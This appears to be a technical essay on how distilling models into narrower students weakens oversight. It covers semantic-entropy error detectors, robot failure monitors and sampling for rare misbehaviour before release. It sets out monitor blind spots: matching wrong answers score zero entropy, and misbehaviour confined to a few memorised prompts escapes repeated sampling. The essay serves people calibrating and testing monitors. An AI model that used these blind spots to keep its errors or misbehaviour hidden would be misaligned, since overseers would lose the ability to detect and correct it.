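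Developers can instead keep using best-of-n and train the model to make the selected output good, rather than every output. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods for doing this. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and to include more variety as n grows. This is slower than generating a single sample, but it suits a developer who knows that a reviewer will choose among sixteen samples.

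## What is lost when models are monitored by repeated sampling

A reviewer who gets sixteen nearly identical candidates from a narrow student can easily see the lack of variety. It is harder to notice in monitoring, because a safe and well-informed model would also produce matching samples. Overseers treat disagreement between a language model's answers as a warning of error, and researchers have tested this on distilled students. Overseers also compare a robot's sampled plans to predict failures, and draw thousands of samples before release to find rare misbehaviour. For these two uses, the effect of distillation mostly has to be inferred from how the methods work.

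### When wrong answers match

To compute semantic entropy, an overseer samples several answers to one question, say ten. A second model compares each answer with one member of each existing group and adds it to a group if the two answers imply each other. An answer that fits no group starts a new one. If p is the share of the answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Ten wrong answers that split into groups of 4, 3 and 3 have a semantic entropy of 1.57 bits (using the base-2 logarithm), which a monitor would normally flag. If all ten wrong answers are identical, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical right answers.

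*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, a study from July 2026, measured how often this happens. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave exactly the same answer ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. In one example, a model said nine times out of nine that the Denver Broncos wore orange in Super Bowl 50, when they wore white.

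The researchers then tried to make such errors visible by training models on several wordings of each correct answer, on preference pairs that favoured varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, or on both. After this training, the answers about the Broncos were still wrong but no longer matched one another, and included blue, crimson, and black and gold. The table averages the AUROC of semantic entropy over three models and three sets of questions.

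| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one wording per answer | 0.74 |
| Several wordings | 0.75 |
| Preference for varied sets | 0.75 |
| Several wordings, then preference | 0.76 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved about half of the total improvement, so variety in the training data can explain at most the other half. Some of the training also made the models less accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 69% to 61% after training on several wordings and to 56% after ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed at 69% to 70% after preference training alone.

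Raising the sampling temperature did not improve the untrained models' average AUROC, which was 0.71 at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 and 0.70 at 1.2, even though the last setting also used more samples. An overseer therefore can't count on a higher temperature to restore useful disagreement among samples.

This study did not test any distilled students. Its results suggest that if a student repeats itself more than its teacher, more of its errors would go undetected, but less variation can also remove false alarms. When asked to name the border between India and Pakistan, one model sometimes answered "Line of Control" and sometimes added "International Border". The study counted its answer as correct, but the variation gave it a high semantic entropy. A student that always gave the same correct answer would not be flagged. Distillation makes detection worse only if it removes more of the disagreement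 among wrong answers than among right ones.

### Disagreement in distilled reasoning models

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They tested detectors on three students of DeepSeek-R1, R1 itself and several other models, sampling five answers per question. The table gives AUROC averaged over their four sets of questions. SINdex is a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). RACE, their own method, also checks the reasoning the model writes before answering.

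| Model | Semantic entropy | SINdex | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| R1 student, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| R1 student, 14 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, told to reason | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Semantic entropy was only slightly better than guessing on the students, but distillation probably isn't the main reason, because semantic entropy did almost as badly on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that isn't one of R1's students. The version Wang and colleagues tested uses token probabilities, which may carry little information once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. SINdex uses only the text of the answers, and it worked much better on every student.

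SINdex detected the largest student's mistakes slightly better than those of its teacher, R1, on three of the four sets of questions, but much worse on SQuAD, where it scored 0.74 for the student and 0.88 for R1. So distillation doesn't always make disagreement between answers a weaker sign of error, although it may on some material. The comparison is imperfect because SINdex was tested on each model's own mistakes, and the student's might be easier or harder to detect for reasons unrelated to how varied its answers are.

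When the answers agree, the reasoning behind them may still differ. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three of the 7-billion-parameter student's four answers mentioned New York City, but the reasoning diverged and contained unsupported claims. RACE condenses each chain of reasoning to its main steps and measures, among other things, how often the sampled chains contradict the main one. Using RACE raised the largest student's average AUROC to the teacher's level. Sampling the extra answers and scoring them this way took about 49% longer than generating a single answer, and most of that time went on the sampling.

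An overseer can also ask the model how confident it is. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between answers in three reasoning models, including an 8-billion-parameter student of R1. Combining the two signals over two samples worked better than using either alone over eight.

| Signal | Samples | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, humanities |
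|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Both, averaged | 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

These figures are averages over the three models, so they don't show whether the student differed from the others. But they suggest that when repeated samples disagree less, an overseer can make up for it with another signal, such as the single-pass scores.

Disagreement can also survive in a student that has become overconfident. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterwards. It attributes many of these failures to overconfidence that the teacher acquired in reinforcement learning and passed on. Such students often had a much higher pass@16 than majority-vote accuracy, so the right answer was still among the sixteen samples. An overseer who took only the majority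 answer would miss it, but checking the samples for disagreement could still reveal that something was wrong.

### Robot failure detectors

Robot policies usually replan before finishing an action chunk, so consecutive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to detect erratic behaviour. Its detector, STAC, samples a batch of plans each time the robot replans and measures how much the distribution of plans has changed since the previous batch, comparing only the movements that both batches cover. STAC adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

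STAC doesn't need variety within a batch of plans. Suppose it measured only the change in the share of plans that pass an obstacle on the left. A policy that keeps splitting its plans evenly between left and right would add nothing to the total, while a policy whose plans all switch sides together would add 1 with each switch. A one-step student that produces only one plan at a time can still switch sides like this.

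A narrow student might even cause fewer false alarms. When a varied policy commits to going left, the share of its plans that go left rises from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.5 to the total although nothing is wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that STAC tends to treat such moments as uncertain.

STAC can't detect a failure when the policy consistently follows a bad plan. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that uses video of the robot to judge whether it is making progress. Together, the two methods detected over 97% of failures in their tests. The vision-language model works however little the policy's outputs vary, but it took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision.

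Römer and colleagues measure the scatter within a single batch of sampled plans. Their action-chunk entropy, or ACE, divides the possible positions into bins and computes the entropy of the sampled positions at each future time step. If the plans form two tight clusters, half going left and half going right, the entropy at one step is 0.69 nats. If they are spread evenly over eight bins, it is 2.08 nats. ACE can therefore distinguish a clear choice between two routes from real confusion, which variance can't do because two clusters far apart also have a high variance. But if a student always produces the same plan, ACE is zero whether or not the robot is about to fail.

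Other detectors rely mainly on the robot's observations. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, wanted to avoid the delay of sampling several plans. Their preferred score, logpZO, is computed by a model trained on observations from successful runs, and rises when an observation is unfamiliar. Römer and colleagues use a similar score, RND-OE. Their full detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both RND-OE and ACE exceed their thresholds, because an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure.

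Römer and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks. The accuracy in the table averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column is an inference about a student that always produces the same plan for the same observation.

| Detector | What it measures | Accuracy | With such a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Change between batches of plans | 0.68 | Can still detect switching |
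| ACE | Scatter within a batch | 0.74 | Gives no signal |
| RND-OE | Unfamiliar observations | 0.67 | Can still work |
| logpZO | Unfamiliar observations | 0.69 | Can still work |
| FIPER | ACE and RND-OE together | 0.78 | Never raises an alarm |

FIPER was the most accurate detector, but it would fail completely on such a student because ACE could never pass its threshold. The overseer would have to rely on observations alone, which would lower accuracy by about ten points if the results carried over.

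All three groups tested ordinary diffusion or flow policies rather than distilled one-step students. Real students may not be this uniform, since some keep several ways of acting. A student might also produce a single plan in familiar scenes but scattered plans in unfamiliar ones, where ACE relies on the scatter. A fast student also samples a batch of plans more quickly, which weakens one reason for avoiding ACE and STAC.

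*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines run-time monitoring with a method that traces successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them. Tracing helps developers find the cause of a failure even if the policy's plans never varied, but only after the failure has happened.

### Looking for rare behaviour before release

Suppose a teacher misbehaves once in 1,000 samples and its student once in 100,000. An evaluator who draws 3,000 samples from each has a 95% chance of seeing the teacher misbehave but only a 3% chance with the student. The evaluator would need about 300,000 student samples to have a 95% chance. If the student uses a tenth of the compute per sample, the compute for 3,000 teacher samples would produce 30,000 student samples, which give only a 26% chance.

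A clean result therefore can't show whether distillation removed the behaviour or only made it rarer. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely, with "rarer" meaning once in 100,000 samples. After 3,000 clean samples, the probability that the behaviour is gone rises from 50% to only 51%. After 300,000 it is 95%, but the evaluator still can't rule out a behaviour that appears once in ten million samples.

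How the evaluator divides the samples between prompts also matters, especially if the student learned from one stored answer per prompt. Suppose the teacher has a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving each time it answers a prompt. A student that memorised its training answers might misbehave every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. The table shows the chance of catching each model with 3,000 samples.

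| Test | Teacher | Memorising student |
|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, 100 samples each | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 95% | 95% |

The two models misbehave equally often overall, but repeatedly sampling the same prompt gives no new information about this student. An evaluator who suspects a student produces a narrow range of outputs should therefore use more prompts and take fewer samples of each.

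Someone who can read both models' token probabilities can also estimate the student's rate without waiting for it to misbehave. The first step is to collect harmful outputs from the teacher. For each output y, the evaluator divides the student's probability of writing it, q(y), by the teacher's, p(y). Then

student's rate ≈ teacher's rate × average of q(y)/p(y) over the teacher's harmful outputs

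For each harmful output the teacher produced, we can take the ratio of the student's probability of producing it to the teacher's. If the teacher misbehaved in 50 of 50,000 samples and the average ratio for those 50 is 0.01, the student's estimated rate of misbehaviour is one in 100,000. This method, called importance sampling, is a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events, and it would help to distinguish a behaviour that is nearly gone from one that is uncommon. However, the estimate leaves out harmful outputs that only the student produces, and for long outputs a few very large ratios can dominate the average. The method is also hard to apply to few-step image models, which don't normally provide a probability for a finished picture.

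The direct evidence on rare outputs comes from Angell and colleagues, who compared two safety-trained models. The models looked equally safe when sampled once per request, but not when sampled 10,000 times. They weren't teacher and student, so the experiment can't show how often distillation causes such a gap.

### Why test results don't transfer between teacher and student

Even if 3,000 samples from the student show no misbehavior, the teacher may still misbehave once in 1,000 samples. Testing the student to save compute is therefore a poor way to approve the teacher. Testing only the teacher is also risky, because distillation can add faults as well as remove them. For example, a student trained with forward KL can produce outputs that its teacher almost never would.

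*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of more than 120 language models. Models with the same base architecture scored from 2.6 to 56.9 out of 100 for adversarial robustness. The tests make small changes to the wording of simple classification problems and check whether the model still answers correctly. Deniz and colleagues attribute the gap to training the student on the teacher's outputs without later training it on its own, which they say causes entropy to collapse.

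The size of the drop is a reason for some caution about that explanation. Guessing among two or three labels would score between 33 and 50, so if the score is simple accuracy, 2.6 suggests that the student often failed to give a usable answer. Overseers would need to know about that fault too, but it is different from being fooled by changes in wording. In either case, the good result for one model is almost no evidence of how the other behaves.

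Test results for one student may not hold for another student of the same teacher. In *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), small students learned to choose which software function a request called for, and whether a training run collapsed depended on the random seed. Students from one group of collapsed runs still wrote well-formed answers but confidently chose the wrong function, for example listing equipment when the user wanted to return it. Cui and Pei also found that students trained separately on the same task can differ. An evaluator therefore has to test the student that the developer will release, and test again if the developer retrains it.

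A warning signal from one model is somewhat less useful for flagging another model's errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* used a fine-tuned model's semantic entropy to flag errors the model had made before fine-tuning. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.71 using the original model's own semantic entropy. The transferred signal was better for Qwen and worse for Llama on all three sets of questions. A student and teacher often differ more than two versions of one model do, so disagreement between a student's answers may be a weaker guide to its teacher's errors. Phillips and colleagues trained small networks to predict how much a language model's answers would vary. The networks that ranked questions most like the language model did were generally the best at detecting its errors, with a correlation of 0.65.

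### Resetting the alarm

An alarm threshold set for the teacher may miss the student's errors, even if disagreement among the student's answers still separates right from wrong. Suppose that when the teacher is wrong, ten sampled answers typically split 4, 3 and 3 by meaning, which gives 1.57 bits of semantic entropy, and the overseer sets the threshold at 1 bit. If the student's answers typically split 8, 1 and 1 when it is wrong, their entropy is only 0.92 bits, and the threshold misses them. If the student's answers rarely split more evenly than 9 to 1 when it is right, which gives 0.47 bits, lowering the threshold to 0.5 bits would catch those errors with few false alarms. No threshold would catch a wrong answer that the student repeats all ten times, because its entropy is zero.

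The threshold may have to go up or down. Zucchet and Linderman showed that a student's entropy can end up above or below its teacher's, depending largely on the training objective. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during pretraining and found that most students that became better at predicting text also became less confident. Using an old threshold for such a student could cause many false alarms instead of missed errors.

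The right threshold can change with the training method. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning*, letting 80% of correct answers on SQuAD pass without an alarm required a token-entropy threshold of 1.28 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.68 after diversity training. An overseer can set the threshold for a student by collecting the student's own answers, checking which are correct and choosing the value that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

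The robot detectors already work in a similar way, since their developers set each threshold from a policy's own successful runs. Collecting those runs on a real robot takes time, however fast the student plans. Römer and colleagues used ten successful runs for each real-world task. Even if the threshold is set at the highest score from ten runs, up to about 9% of later successes can trigger false alarms.

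Successful runs can't show whether the detector would catch a failure. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only false alarms. If a student always produces the same plan, ACE is zero in every run, so the detector raises no false alarms during calibration and then misses every failure. An overseer who replaces a teacher with a student should also test the detector on known failures, such as simulated crashes or questions the student gets wrong.
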